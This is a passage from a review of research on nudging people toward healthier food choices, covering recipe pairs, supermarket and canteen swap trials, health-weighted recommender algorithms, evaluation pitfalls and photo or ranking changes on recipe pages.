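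The students guessed correctly 51.1% of the time, no better than chance. In a second study, 111 other students also saw the ingredients and guessed correctly 56.7% of the time. Those who relied mainly on the ingredients did best, at 62.5%, while those who relied on the photograph were right 49.5% of the time. Students who cared about healthy eating did not guess significantly better than the rest.

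Some photographs were misleading. One showed a baked chicken dish next to cheesy pasta that was not part of the recipe, and the chicken looked deep-fried. Even with an obvious clue in the titles, 31.6% of the students picked "Lower Fat Banana Bread II" as fattier than "Banana Nut Bread III".

The students tended to find the fattier dish more appealing, even though they could not identify it. Elsweiler and colleagues call this an implicit preference for fat, but they do not say how often students chose the fattier dish, so the size of the preference is unclear. Fatty dishes may instead look better in photographs, or the students may have noticed something in the recipes that they could not put into words.

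### Picking pairs that the leaner dish should win

Elsweiler and colleagues then looked for pairs in which the leaner dish was also more attractive. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 14,568 pairs of similar Allrecipes dishes to predict which dish had the higher average rating. One version used the ten most informative features, including popularity, fat content and the colourfulness of the photograph. Another used only five properties of each photograph: sharpness, brightness, colourfulness, contrast and entropy, a measure of how varied the image is.

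These models correctly predicted the students' choices from the first two studies only 54–58% of the time. However, they had been trained on other people's ratings and had no information about the students' tastes.

For the final study, Elsweiler and colleagues took matched pairs of recipes with a large difference in fat, typically about 8.4 g per 100 g. From these they selected 25 pairs in which the ten-feature model predicted that people would choose the leaner dish, and 25 in which the photograph model predicted this. They also required that people would see the two dishes as substitutes. In each of 16 pairs, 138 people (134 elsewhere in the paper) chose the recipe they preferred.

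Participants chose the leaner dish 62.2% of the time. They chose it 65.2% of the time when the photograph model picked the pair and 59.3% when the other model did. Nobody edited the photographs or attached a health message, so the nudge is implicit and works only through the choice of which two dishes to show. It seems a site can lead people to leaner dishes by showing them ones that look good.

However, Elsweiler and colleagues compared their result with the 50% expected from random choices, not with a randomised group that saw pairs chosen without the models, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. If people would otherwise have chosen the leaner dish half the time, the nudge cuts fat by about 0.122 × 8.4 = 1.0 g per 100 g of food. If the site would otherwise have shown only the fattier dish, adding the leaner one cuts fat by about 0.622 × 8.4 = 5.2 g per 100 g. The first two studies suggest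 that people usually prefer fattier dishes, which would put the benefit somewhat above 1 g, but those studies used different people and different pairs.

The study has other limitations. Each model supplied only 25 pairs, so a few very good photographs could account for much of the difference between the two models. Participants also had to choose one dish from every pair. Vegetarians sometimes had to choose between two meat dishes, and with the ten-feature model they picked the leaner one only 48.7% of the time. The study tested only fat, so some of the leaner dishes may have had more sugar. Elsweiler and colleagues did not measure satisfaction, and they acknowledge that their result does not show that people were happy with their choice or would cook the dish.

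The participants had also not asked for a particular dish before they saw the pair. Giving up a dish you have already picked is a bigger step than choosing between two new ones. Trials of food swaps in simulated shops test more directly whether people will give up their first choice.

### Swaps at the supermarket

In a food swap, the shop offers a healthier product in place of the one a shopper has chosen. *A Systematic Review of Marketing Practices Used in Online Grocery Shopping* classifies swaps as a type of recommendation system. Unlike the recipe pairs, most swaps are explicit nudges, because the shop tells people that the alternative is healthier.

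*Effect of food swap recommendations on the healthfulness and carbon footprint* (Grummon, O'Sullivan and colleagues, PLOS Medicine, August 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,201 American adults. The researchers built an online shop with 5,550 real products and asked participants to shop there three times, about a week apart. Everyone used the ordinary shop on the first visit. For the other two visits, the researchers randomly assigned participants to be offered health swaps, climate swaps, both or neither.

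Participants had a budget of about $50 for six groups of food, including drinks, ready meals, meat and snacks. To make them choose seriously, the researchers told them that 25 people would receive their groceries and any money left over. (In the end, those 25 got a further $50 instead.)

In the health swaps group, every product had a grade of A, B, C, D or F next to it. When a shopper tried to add a product with a C, D or F to their cart, the shop offered up to eight similar products with an A or B, and the shopper could ask for more. The grades came from the Ofcom score, which British regulators use to decide which foods companies may advertise to children. Grummon and colleagues converted it to a scale from 1 to 100, where higher is healthier.

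On the first visit, the average score was 57.7. Health swaps raised it by 4.7 points compared with the group that had no swaps (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 6.0), a medium effect of about half a standard deviation. The chosen food also had less sugar and saturated fat and more fibre per 100 g, but not significantly less salt. Climate swaps, which recommended lower-carbon products, raised the score by 2.4 points without mentioning health.

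This study had a randomised control group, so it is much better evidence than the recipe study. But most of the improvement probably did not come from people accepting swaps. The shop offered people in the health group an average of 2.3 swaps per visit, and they accepted 27% of them, or roughly 0.6 per visit.

Participants selected about 11.3 items per visit, so raising the average score by 4.7 points requires about 53 extra points per visit. For swaps alone to produce this gain, each accepted swap would have to improve a product by about 85 points on a scale that ends at 100. Even at a generous 30 points each, swaps would account for only about a third of the improvement.

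The rest presumably came from the grades, which shoppers saw before the shop offered them any swaps. Some shoppers may also have wanted to please the researchers, since they could tell which version of the shop they were in. Grummon and colleagues suspect that the labels alone led people to healthier products, but they always combined labels with swaps, so they could not separate the two effects. Their trial is therefore strong evidence for the combination but fairly weak evidence for swaps alone.

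### Why an earlier trial found so little

An earlier British trial, *Offering within-category food swaps to reduce energy density of food purchases* (Forwood, Ahern and colleagues, 2015), had a less encouraging result. Participants had a 12-item shopping list and £25 to spend in a simulated supermarket with about 11,000 products. Four groups were offered swaps with fewer calories per gram, and a fifth group was offered none. The trial randomised 1,610 people but could analyse only 720, mostly because the others did not finish, although the losses were similar in every group.

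The shop offered people an average of 4.1 swaps each. Half of them accepted one or none, and 47% refused every swap. Their food contained 24 kJ less energy per 100 g than the food of the group without swaps, a reduction of about 2% that was not statistically significant. If they had accepted every swap, the reduction would have been 83 kJ per 100 g.

The figures don't support the idea that shoppers in 2026 were simply more willing to accept swaps. Adding up the acceptances that Forwood and colleagues report for each type of food gives a rate of about 23%, not far below the 27% in the American trial. The British shoppers also received more offers, so they accepted about one swap per basket, compared with roughly 0.6 in 2026.

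The trials differed in several other ways. Forwood and colleagues tested swaps alone, without health grades on the products. Their rules for swaps were also stricter than the American shop's. An alternative had to come from the same shelf and be within 10% of the original's weight and price. People saw at most two alternatives, and if more qualified, the software picked two at random. These rules made the swaps realistic but limited how much healthier they could be. The American shop could recommend products from elsewhere in the same department and did not match prices.

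The American trial also measured each person's shopping before the nudge, which made a difference easier to detect. The two trials' results for energy per 100 g, which both measured, may not be very far apart. Health swaps in the American trial lowered energy by 16.9 kcal (about 71 kJ) per 100 g, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 12 kJ to a reduction of 130 kJ. This overlaps with the British trial's interval, which runs from a reduction of 52 kJ to an increase of 4 kJ. The American baskets also included drinks, which the British researchers left out.

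### Most people refuse most swaps

Three other trials found even lower acceptance. In *Prominent positioning and food swaps are effective interventions*, Koutoukidis, Jebb and colleagues (2019) offered British shoppers swaps for products with less saturated fat, and the median shopper accepted 14% of them. The swaps still reduced saturated fat by 2.0 percentage points, from 25.7% of the energy in the basket. Listing the products with the least saturated fat first, without telling shoppers, reduced it by 5.0 points. Adding swaps to the reordered list did not reduce it significantly further.

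*A randomised experiment of health, cost and social norm message frames* (Bunten, Porter and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the wording of the offer affected how many swaps people accepted. People told that the alternative had fewer calories accepted 14.3% of the swaps, those told it was cheaper accepted 11.5%, and those told that shoppers preferred it accepted 13.2%. The differences were not significant.

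The trial closest to choosing a dish is *Strategies to reduce the energy content of foods pre-ordered for lunch* (Breathnach, Lally and colleagues, 2022), in which 2,150 working adults ordered lunch from a real British canteen's menu on a simulated website. If someone picked the beef lasagne (680 kcal), the site might suggest haddock (415 kcal) or a beef sandwich (336 kcal). People accepted 14% of the swaps overall. Lunches averaged 819 kcal without swap offers and 47 kcal less with them, or 66 kcal less when the offers also gave the calorie saving in minutes of walking.

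| Trial | What people chose | Swaps offered per person | Share accepted | Difference from the group without swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwood and colleagues | Groceries from a list | 4.1 | About 23% | 24 kJ less per 100 g, not significant |
| Koutoukidis and colleagues | Groceries from a list | 7 (median) | 14% (median) | Saturated fat 2.0 points lower as a share of energy |
| Bunten and colleagues | Groceries from a list | 3.2 | 13% | No group without swaps |
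| Breathnach and colleagues | A canteen lunch | 2.1 | 14% | 47 to 66 kcal less |
| Grummon and colleagues | Groceries, with health grades | 2.3 | 27% | 4.7 points healthier out of 100 |

People seem to want a swap that serves the same purpose as the original. In *Experience of Using an Online Pre-Ordering System for A Workplace Canteen* (Breathnach, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2020), 30 employees talked through their choices as they made them, and they were more willing to switch to food that was similar in taste, texture and how filling it was. Automatic matching does not always find such a swap. The software that Bunten and colleagues used sometimes suggested salsa to people who had chosen crisps, because both were on the same virtual shelf.

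People may be less likely to accept swaps that improve a meal more. Forwood and colleagues found that shoppers were less likely to accept swaps with larger calorie reductions. But Bunten and colleagues cite an earlier trial of salt swaps in which larger reductions did not lower acceptance. Perhaps people expect a biscuit with far fewer calories to taste worse but do not notice the salt content of bread.

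People do not choose on similarity alone. In the canteen, they accepted 106 of the 572 swaps for hot main dishes (19%) but only 49 of the 563 for soups and sandwiches (9%), even though the alternatives to hot dishes were often quite different meals. Price may explain this, as the alternatives to hot dishes were £1.36 cheaper on average, compared with 54p for soups and sandwiches. Across the whole menu, each extra pound off was associated with 85% higher odds of acceptance. However, the researchers did not assign prices at random, and no one was spending their own money.

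Forwood and colleagues found that the odds of accepting a swap were 22% higher when people saw the offer as soon as they picked a product than when they saw it at the checkout.

### Do swaps annoy people?

People who refuse most swaps generally still like being offered them. In the trial by Koutoukidis and colleagues, 76% of those who received swaps wanted them in their usual shop. Among the canteen users in the 2022 trial, 65% found swaps acceptable and 16% found them unacceptable. In the American trial, 85% approved of shops offering health swaps. That figure covers 1,030 people, but only 901 were in the groups that received swaps, so it apparently includes people who had never seen one.

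These approval figures have no baseline. Of the five trials, only the one by Forwood and colleagues compared how people with and without swaps rated their shopping. On a seven-step scale from "terrible" to "excellent", people offered swaps gave ratings 0.36 steps higher (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.63). The offers do not seem to have spoiled the experience, even though almost half of these people refused every swap. But the question was about the website as a whole, and people may have rated it highly because it seemed clever or helpful.

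Grummon and colleagues found that people who received health swaps reported slightly more guilt, shame and worry while shopping than the group without swaps, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. Positive emotions such as pride did not increase significantly. A recipe site that showed a leaner dish with a good photograph and no comment might avoid this effect, because it would not tell people that their first choice was unhealthy.

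None of these trials measured choice satisfaction, so someone who swapped the lasagne for the haddock may have been less pleased with the choice. Breathnach and colleagues note that people in the canteen trial judged the swaps without tasting them, and might have found them less acceptable if they had tasted the food and not enjoyed it.

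## What happens when the algorithm itself gives weight to health?

To accept a food swap, people must give up something they have already picked. A recommender can act earlier, by counting healthiness as well as predicted liking when it decides which dishes to show. This is an implicit nudge, because users get a healthier list without seeing a health message and can't tell what the ordinary list contained. In tests on old ratings, such lists are much healthier but usually match people's past tastes less well. Hardly any studies have tested whether live users like them as much as ordinary lists.

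### Weighing liking against health

The general form is a weighted average of two numbers for each dish:

score = λ × predicted liking + (1 − λ) × healthiness

The designer sets λ (lambda) between 0, where the system ignores taste, and 1, where it ignores health. Trattner and Elsweiler's survey of food recommenders traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Elsweiler, Harvey and two colleagues. That version subtracts a dish's nutritional "error", its distance from an ideal set of nutrient values, which has the same effect as adding healthiness. The survey suggests starting at λ = 0.5.

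The table applies the formula to five invented dishes. Predicted liking is the predicted star rating divided by 5. Healthiness is (12 − FSA score) / 8, so the healthiest possible dish gets 1 and the least healthy gets 0. For example, the curry's score at λ = 0.8 is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.804.

| Invented dish | Predicted stars | FSA score | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.8 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
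|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbonara | 4.8 | 11 | 0.960 | 0.793 | 0.543 |
| Cheeseburger | 4.6 | 10 | 0.920 | 0.786 | 0.585 |
| Chicken curry | 4.4 | 8 | 0.880 | 0.804 | 0.690 |
| Lentil soup | 3.9 | 5 | 0.780 | 0.799 | 0.828 |
| Steamed vegetables | 3.0 | 4 | 0.600 | 0.680 | 0.800 |

If the site shows only the three dishes with the highest scores, users see these lists:

| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.5 |
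|---|---|---|---|
| Top three | Carbonara, cheeseburger, curry | Curry, soup, carbonara | Soup, vegetables, curry |
| Average predicted stars | 4.60 | 4.37 | 3.77 |
| Average FSA score | 9.7 | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.8 reduces the predicted rating by 0.23 stars and improves the FSA score by 1.7 points. Lowering it again to 0.5 reduces the rating by another 0.60 stars and improves the FSA score by another 2.3 points, so the rating falls almost twice as much for each point of health gained. The rating falls less per point in the first step because the soup is far healthier than the burger it replaces and not much less liked. The carbonara, the least healthy dish, stays in the recommendations after the first step because its predicted rating is so high.

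The effect of λ depends on how liking and healthiness are scaled. In the example, liking ranges from 0.60 to 0.96 and healthiness from 0.125 to 1, so with equal weights of 0.5, healthiness can change a dish's score more than twice as much as liking can. If the designer rescaled each measure so that the best of the five dishes got 1 and the worst got 0, the top three at λ = 0.5 would be soup, curry and cheeseburger, and the vegetables would drop off the list.

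### Re-scoring recipes and meals

In the Allrecipes experiment on nine algorithms, Trattner and Elsweiler multiplied each recipe's score from the algorithm by 13 minus its FSA score. This factor is 9 for the healthiest recipes and 1 for the least healthy. The method leaves no λ to set, but it still gives health a lot of weight. In the invented example, multiplying the predicted stars by this factor produces the same top three as λ = 0.5. Trattner and Elsweiler also tried weighted sums, which did about as badly as random picks. They do not explain why, but a mismatch between the scales of the two scores could be the reason.

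To measure accuracy, the researchers hid a fifth of the ratings at a time and checked whether each user's top five recommendations contained the hidden recipes. Their main measure, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit when a hidden recipe ranks higher.

| Algorithm | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | FSA score before | FSA score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Dirichlet allocation (most accurate) | 0.0395 | 0.0321 | 9.11 | 7.32 |
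| Bayesian personalised ranking | 0.0325 | 0.0205 | 9.25 | 6.72 |
| Most popular recipes | 0.0294 | 0.0228 | 9.00 | 7.33 |
| Recipes similar to those rated | 0.0178 | 0.0109 | 8.65 | 6.12 |
| Random | 0.0029 | 0.0022 | 8.49 | 4.31 |

Adding the health factor reduced the most accurate algorithm's accuracy by 19% and improved its lists by 1.8 FSA points. The lists had been less healthy than the users' own history and became clearly healthier than it. Sugar fell most, from 8.7 g to 4.0 g, and fat fell from 8.7 g to 6.5 g, while sodium hardly changed. Other algorithms lost up to 39% of their accuracy. With the health factor, the most accurate algorithm was still more accurate than the unmodified list of popular recipes, and its lists were 1.7 points healthier. A site that now ranks by popularity could therefore improve both accuracy and healthiness by switching to this algorithm with the health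 factor included.

Li and Tao used the same factor on computer-assembled three-course meals. They measured recall, the share of a user's hidden meals that appear among the top 20 recommendations. With the most accurate algorithm and the denser of their two datasets, re-scoring cut recall from 0.375 to 0.282 and improved the average FSA score from 9.32 to 8.37. It also raised the healthier half of the meals from 46% to 90% of total prominence, a measure that gives less weight to lower positions in the list.

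They compared this with a blunter method, which removed every meal with an FSA score above 8. The lists' FSA score improved to 7.59, but recall fell to 0.068. Much of that drop occurred because the users' past meals averaged about 9.4, so the filter removed most of the hidden meals that the algorithm was supposed to find. We cannot tell from this result whether people would have disliked the meals that remained.

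Re-scoring can only promote dishes that the site has. Trattner and Elsweiler therefore also tried balancing whole days, so that a rich dinner could follow a light lunch. They combined 3,893 breakfasts, lunches and dinners in every possible way and kept the 141 million plans with at least 1,600 kcal. Only four of the recipes met all seven WHO goals on their own, but 1,358 of the plans did. That is about one plan in 100,000, even without considering users' tastes. In an earlier test that started from users' tastes, Elsweiler and Harvey found a suitable plan for 63% of 6,400 combinations of a taste profile and an invented person's age, build and activity.

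### A small weight that is not so small

Starke, Trattner and colleagues (2021), in *The Cholesterol Factor*, built a health score for people who need to lower their cholesterol, using Norwegian dietary guidelines. A recipe gets between −5 and +5 points each for fat, saturated fat and sugar, according to the share of its calories that each supplies. Fat at 25% of calories earns 1 point, for instance, and fat at 80% or more costs 5. The total runs from −15 to +15, and the system adds it to the predicted star rating:

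final score = predicted rating + weight × cholesterol score

The test used 1,031 Allrecipes dishes with 50,681 ratings. Accuracy here means precision, the share of the top five recommendations that the user had rated 4 or 5 stars.

| Weight | Precision | Average cholesterol score of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970 | −0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.969 | 3.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.969 | 4.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.962 | 4.88 |
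| 0.5 | 0.821 | 4.96 |
| 1 | 0.651 | 5.04 |

Raising the weight on health to about 0.1 makes the recommended lists healthier with almost no loss of precision. Beyond that, precision falls and the lists hardly get any healthier, probably because the system has already found the healthiest recipes available. Starke and colleagues recommend giving health a little weight, around 0.1.

But the health score spans 30 points, so a weight of 0.1 can change the gap between two recipes by up to three stars on a five-star scale. A dish with a predicted 4.6 stars and a cholesterol score of −8 drops to 3.8, while a dish with a predicted 4.2 stars and a score of +5 rises to 4.7. Users' ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.82 stars. Changing the ranking that much should reduce accuracy somewhat, so the near-perfect precision may be due more to the test than to the recommendations.

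### Newer systems, including language models

More recent systems use a healthiness score that varies from person to person. *MOPI-HFRS* (Zhang, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) balances preference, personal health needs and nutritional variety, using medical and dietary data from a large American health survey. *MORL-A2C* (2026) reorders that system's lists using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. Unlike a formula such as the one above, which scores each dish alone, this method can account for the other dishes in the list.

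Researchers need a different measure of healthiness when users have personal health needs. *GLEN-Bench* (2026) uses H-Score@20, the share of the top 20 foods that match at least one of the user's health or nutrition requirements. A low-salt cake could therefore count as a success for someone who needs less salt and less sugar.

*Beyond Similarity* (2026), a study of food substitution in charitable food agencies, found almost no relation between how well a food fitted people's habits and how well it suited their health (a correlation of −0.067). This suggests that people like some healthy foods, but that a system will not find them by predicting habits alone. The choice of weights still matters because, according to the study, it can change which food ranks first.

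A language model can also write the recommendations. Left to itself, it might suggest almost anything, so Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-RAG Approach for Healthy Eating Index-Informed Personalized Food Recommendations*, let it choose only from a list that other software has already scored for health. The software first retrieves foods that match a summary of the person's health and diet. It then calculates how much adding each food, or substituting it for another, would change the person's score out of 100 on the Healthy Eating Index. The ranking uses a familiar formula:

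score = α × change in the Healthy Eating Index + β × fit with the person's profile

The language model, one of OpenAI's GPT models, receives the top foods with their nutrition data, along with the person's profile and current diet, and writes suggestions with reasons. It might suggest replacing a salty main course with a similar one that has less salt. In the prototype app, the nudge is implicit unless the user opens the reasons, which makes it explicit.

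Wang and colleagues simulated the system's effect using the records of 2,416 people from the same American health survey. The average index rose by 6.45 points, and the share of people above 50 rose from 45% to 61%. But nobody received any advice, and the calculation assumes that everyone follows every recommendation, whereas people in the swap trials accepted between 13% and 27% of the offers. If people adopted a quarter of the changes and the benefit shrank in proportion, the gain would be about 1.6 points. Wang and colleagues also did not measure whether people would enjoy the food.

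### Why old ratings cannot settle the trade-off

In the two Allrecipes experiments, the best algorithms scored 0.04 for accuracy in Trattner and Elsweiler's test and 0.97 in the cholesterol study. The measures differ, but most of the gap probably comes from how each test handled recipes that a user had not rated. Trattner and Elsweiler's algorithms chose from all 1,963 recipes, and any recipe the user had not rated counted as a miss. In the cholesterol study, the average user had rated 63 of the 1,031 recipes, or about 6%. Precision of 0.97 would be practically impossible if the other 94% counted as misses, so the test seems to have ranked only recipes that the user had rated.

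Both approaches mislead when the question is about health. A missing rating usually means that the user never saw or tried the dish, not that they disliked it. Health weighting deliberately recommends dishes that people have not been choosing, so a test that counts unrated dishes as misses penalises it even when users would have loved them. A test that uses only rated dishes is too lenient, because people mostly rate food they have chosen to cook. In the cholesterol study, 87% of the ratings were 4 or 5 stars, and even a random ordering reached a precision of 0.70 in the top ten. Such a test can't detect the damage from recommending dishes that a user would never consider, because those dishes are not in the data.

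Past ratings also depend on what the site displayed. Suppose people like a carbonara and a lentil soup equally, and 2% of those who see either dish cook it and give it five stars. If the site shows the carbonara to 10,000 people and the soup to 1,000, the carbonara collects 200 ratings and the soup 20. In the test, an algorithm that recommends the carbonara to everyone will then look ten times as successful as one that recommends the soup to everyone.

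Some evidence suggests that exposure matters this much for food. *Cyber Food Swamps* (2024), a study of delivery platforms, found that a 10% increase in the share of fast-food restaurants available to a customer raised the probability of ordering fast food by 22%. Li and Tao's users had eaten slightly less healthily than the average available meal (9.37 against 9.28 in the denser dataset), but that difference could reflect their tastes, the recipes Allrecipes had shown them, or both.

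Repetition distorts the results too. *FairFRESH* (2026), a system for recommending food to households, reached a recall of 0.293 among its top 20 foods for 400 test users. But the person had eaten 96.6% of those foods the day before, and without data on the previous day's food, recall fell to 0.083. Repeating yesterday's food did better than the trained model, with a recall of 0.321. A nudge is supposed to change what people eat, so a test that gives a system a high score for predicting no change is a poor way to evaluate one.

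The healthiness figures are also limited because they describe the lists, not what people pick from them. In the invented example, the top three improve by 1.7 FSA points when λ falls from 1 to 0.8. Suppose that half of the users choose the carbonara from the first list, 30% the burger and 20% the curry, for an average FSA score of 10.1. If 60% choose the carbonara, 30% the curry and 10% the soup after the soup replaces the burger, the average falls to 9.5. That is an improvement of 0.6 points, about a third of the improvement in the list.

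### What live users have done

Showing people the lists and recording their responses avoids these problems, but few researchers have done it. Trattner and Elsweiler wrote in 2017 that they knew of no full online evaluation of a food recommender. The review *Integrating Digital Food Nudges and Recommender Systems* calls studies with users the most effective way to assess these systems. Yet there seems to be no published experiment that randomly gives people either an ordinary selection or one made healthier without telling them, then compares how healthy their liked dishes are, how many dishes they like and how satisfied they are.

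*Yum-me* tested its recommender with sixty people, who first stated their diet and health goals and taught the system their tastes by comparing pictures of food. They then saw ten meals from Yum-me and ten from a comparison system, in random order, and dragged each one into a bucket marked "Yummy" or "No way". Each meal vanished once sorted, so that people would not try to balance the buckets. They accepted 72.5% of Yum-me's meals and 50.8% of the others.

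However, both systems chose from meals that already fitted the person's nutritional goals. The comparison system picked ten of 500 such meals at random, while Yum-me also considered taste. The study therefore shows that personalisation makes healthy meals much more appealing, which matters for a site that has already decided to recommend them. It has no no-nudge baseline, because it did not test how many meals people would have liked if the system had ignored health. It also did not measure satisfaction beyond the two buckets. The accepted meals met most of people's goals, such as fewer calories, but did not keep protein or fat steady for those who wanted that, and meals chosen to reduce fat also had less protein.

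The recipe pairs of Elsweiler and colleagues are another case of silent selection, but that study also lacked a no-nudge baseline. *Nudging Towards Health?* compared two kinds of selection in an experiment with 600 people. Those shown non-personalised recipes chose healthier ones than those shown recipes matched to their tastes. Neither selection gave weight to health, but the result confirms with live choices that the algorithm's selection affects how healthily people choose. *The Interplay between Food Knowledge, Nudges, and Preference Elicitation Methods*, by El Majjodi, Starke and colleagues, found in a study of 360 people that the way a system asks about tastes can also matter.

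The University of Cambridge's *healthy choices in online delivery apps* describes the closest real-world example, a British trial with a restaurant chain on a large delivery platform. The researchers reordered parts of the menu by a combined score for health and revenue, which put lower-calorie dishes that sold well at the top. The score used each dish's revenue instead of a prediction of how much an individual customer would like it. The University of Cambridge reports that ramen dishes had 47 kcal (5%) fewer and whole orders 82 kcal (4.7%) fewer. The restaurant still offered the same dishes, but it also made healthier noodles the default and prompted customers to switch to a lighter broth, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from the scoring.

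## Does presenting the same dishes differently change what people choose?

A site can also keep the same dishes and change only how it displays them, by reordering the list, swapping the photographs, preselecting an option or adding a message. Any difference in what people choose must then come from the presentation. Starke and colleagues changed the order and photographs of recipes and measured how healthy the chosen dishes were. Jesse, Jannach and Gula (2021), in *Digital Nudging for Online Food Choices*, tested highlighting, preselection, social messages and warnings, but most of their nudges promoted a dish based on its place in the list, not how healthy it was.

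### Scoring a photograph

Starke and colleagues wanted healthy dishes to look better and unhealthy ones to look worse, so they had five students and researchers from the project rate 475 photographs of burgers, salads, pasta and curries from 1 (very unattractive) to 7 (very attractive). Two raters who gave a photograph the same mark counted as agreeing 100%, and each mark of difference lowered that by about 17 percentage points. Agreement averaged 83%, which the researchers considered reliable. This is less impressive than it looks, because two people choosing marks at random would average about 62%.

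The researchers then used linear regression to predict the ratings from five properties that software can measure:

attractiveness = 3.22 × brightness + 8.35 × colourfulness + 0.80 × entropy + 1.42 × sharpness − 4.08 × saturation − 6.53

The formula predicts a photograph's attractiveness in standard deviations above or below the average. Entropy was about 7.4 for a typical picture, while the other properties range from 0 to 1. Saturation is colourfulness in proportion to brightness, and too much of it makes food look worse. Lowering a photograph's brightness from 0.4 to 0.3 and its colourfulness from 0.15 to 0.10, for example, reduces its predicted attractiveness by 0.32 + 0.42 = 0.74 standard deviations. The formula explains only 29% of the variation in the ratings, and it doesn't account for which food is in the picture, which probably matters a great deal.

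### Better pictures for some dishes, worse for others

The main experiment used 32 recipes, half of them healthy. Starke and colleagues edited the photographs of all 16 unhealthy dishes in Photoshop to make them less attractive, while trying to keep the food realistic. For instance, they dimmed one picture and tinted it yellow, and sharply increased the saturation of another. Six of the healthy dishes already had attractive pictures. For the other 10, they replaced the originals with similar professional photographs from Unsplash, a free picture library, that showed most of the recipe's ingredients. These were photographs of other people's dishes, so the nudge raises a question of honesty as well as effectiveness.

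Before the changes, the photographs of healthy and unhealthy dishes were about equally attractive, with published scores averaging 0.54 and 0.50 standard deviations above the mean, respectively. Afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 7, the healthy dishes had a predicted attractiveness of 3.00 and the unhealthy ones 1.42. The unhealthy pictures had dropped by 0.95 points, so roughly 60% of the new gap came from making unhealthy food look worse. A recipe site might commission better photographs of its healthy dishes, but it is much less likely to make its photographs of unhealthy ones less attractive. Improving only the healthy photographs would probably have a smaller effect than the experiment did.

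### What people chose

Each of the 239 participants picked one of eight recipes in each of four searches, and each search used a different version of the page. The versions ranked the recipes by either Allrecipes rating or FSA score, and used either the original or the altered pictures. Every version showed only titles and photographs.

Starke and colleagues give the average FSA score of the chosen dishes for each of the three nudged pages, and the ordinary page's average can be calculated from their other figures. The two pages with original pictures, the ordinary one and the health-ranked one, averaged 7.86 together. The health-ranked page averaged 7.64, so the ordinary page must have averaged 2 × 7.86 − 7.64 = 8.08.

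The last column of the table shows the estimated share of people who chose a healthy dish, calculated from these averages. Healthy dishes averaged 5.5 on the FSA score and unhealthy ones 9.2, so an average of 8.1 means about (9.2 − 8.1) / (9.2 − 5.5) = 30% of choices were healthy. The true share may differ because people may not have spread their choices evenly among the dishes in each group.

| Order of the recipes | Photographs | Average FSA score of chosen dishes | Estimated share choosing a healthy dish |
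|---|---|---|---|
| By users' ratings | Original | 8.1 | 30% |
| By health | Original | 7.64 | 42% |
| By users' ratings | Altered | 7.61 | 43% |
| By health | Altered | 7.32 | 51% |

The health ranking and the altered pictures each improved the average by nearly half a point, and both effects were statistically significant. Together they improved it by about 0.8 points, slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A person's gender, cooking experience and self-rated health did not predict how healthy their chosen dishes were.

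Even with both nudges, people chose healthy dishes only about as often as they would have by clicking at random. The nudges seem to have cancelled out a preference for the less healthy dishes without reversing it. This fits a model of which of the eight recipes people picked, in which each extra FSA point raised a dish's odds of being chosen by about 19%. An average unhealthy dish therefore had almost twice the odds of an average healthy one in the same position with an equally good photograph. Each place further down the list lowered the odds by about 8%, so moving a dish from the bottom to the top multiplied them by 1.8, almost enough to offset the unhealthy dish's advantage. The model explains very little of the variation in choices, which is to be expected because people's tastes in pasta differ.

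The ordinary page's order can't explain why people preferred the unhealthy dishes, because the healthy ones were already slightly higher up, in place 3.9 on average, compared with 5.1 for the unhealthy ones. Popular recipes on Allrecipes are slightly less healthy overall, but the healthy ones among these 32 ranked higher because they had slightly better ratings (4.4 stars on average, against 4.3 for the unhealthy ones that had any ratings). The health ranking moved the healthy dishes to an average place of 2.5 and the unhealthy ones to 6.5, which was a fairly small change. A site whose ordinary search results begin with several burgers and creamy pastas would have more to gain from a new order.

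Participants may also have assumed that the top dish was the one other people liked best, since most recipe sites list popular or relevant recipes first. Diners sometimes favor the last item on a restaurant menu too, but Starke and colleagues found no sign of this in their lists.

### Satisfaction with the altered pages

Participants were about equally satisfied with all four pages. Average satisfaction was 0.02 points lower with the health ranking than with the ranking by ratings, and 0.03 points lower with the altered pictures than with the originals, on a score with a standard deviation of about 0.9. The equivalence tests also favoured no change in satisfaction.

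Those tests covered each nudge separately, but a site might use both. The difference in satisfaction between a page with both nudges and the ordinary page is the sum of the two separate differences, a drop of about 0.06 points. A rough calculation from the published variances gives a 90% confidence interval from a drop of 0.18 to a rise of 0.07, so a fall of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation is unlikely. Satisfaction was also unrelated to the FSA score of the chosen dish (a correlation of −0.02), so people who picked a healthy dish were as satisfied as those who picked an unhealthy one.

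This is the best evidence so far that a nudge can make choices healthier without lowering satisfaction, but the study's conditions favoured that result. Each search was for a different kind of dish, so participants could not notice that a favourite recipe had moved down the list or now had an ugly picture. Starke and colleagues also tested only main dishes, and they suspect that a health ranking might be less effective or more annoying for desserts.

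### Does a new order work elsewhere?

Designers often prefer reordering recipes to filtering them. *Nudging Healthy Choices in Food Search Through List Re-Ranking* (2021) notes that removing unhealthy recipes might leave users dissatisfied, because those recipes tend to be popular. The evidence on reordering recipe search results is mixed. For a University of Bergen master's thesis, *Nudging Healthy Choices in Food Search Through Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labels*, Nyborg-Christensen (2021) asked 728 people to search for recipes with set keywords and pick the ones they liked most. Ranking the results by health did not make their choices healthier.

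The thesis had three times as many participants as the experiment by Starke and colleagues, so its result deserves at least some weight. The results may differ because the gain from reordering depends on where the healthy dishes were before and how many dishes people look at. When the list is short, people can see every recipe after a little scrolling, so the order matters less.

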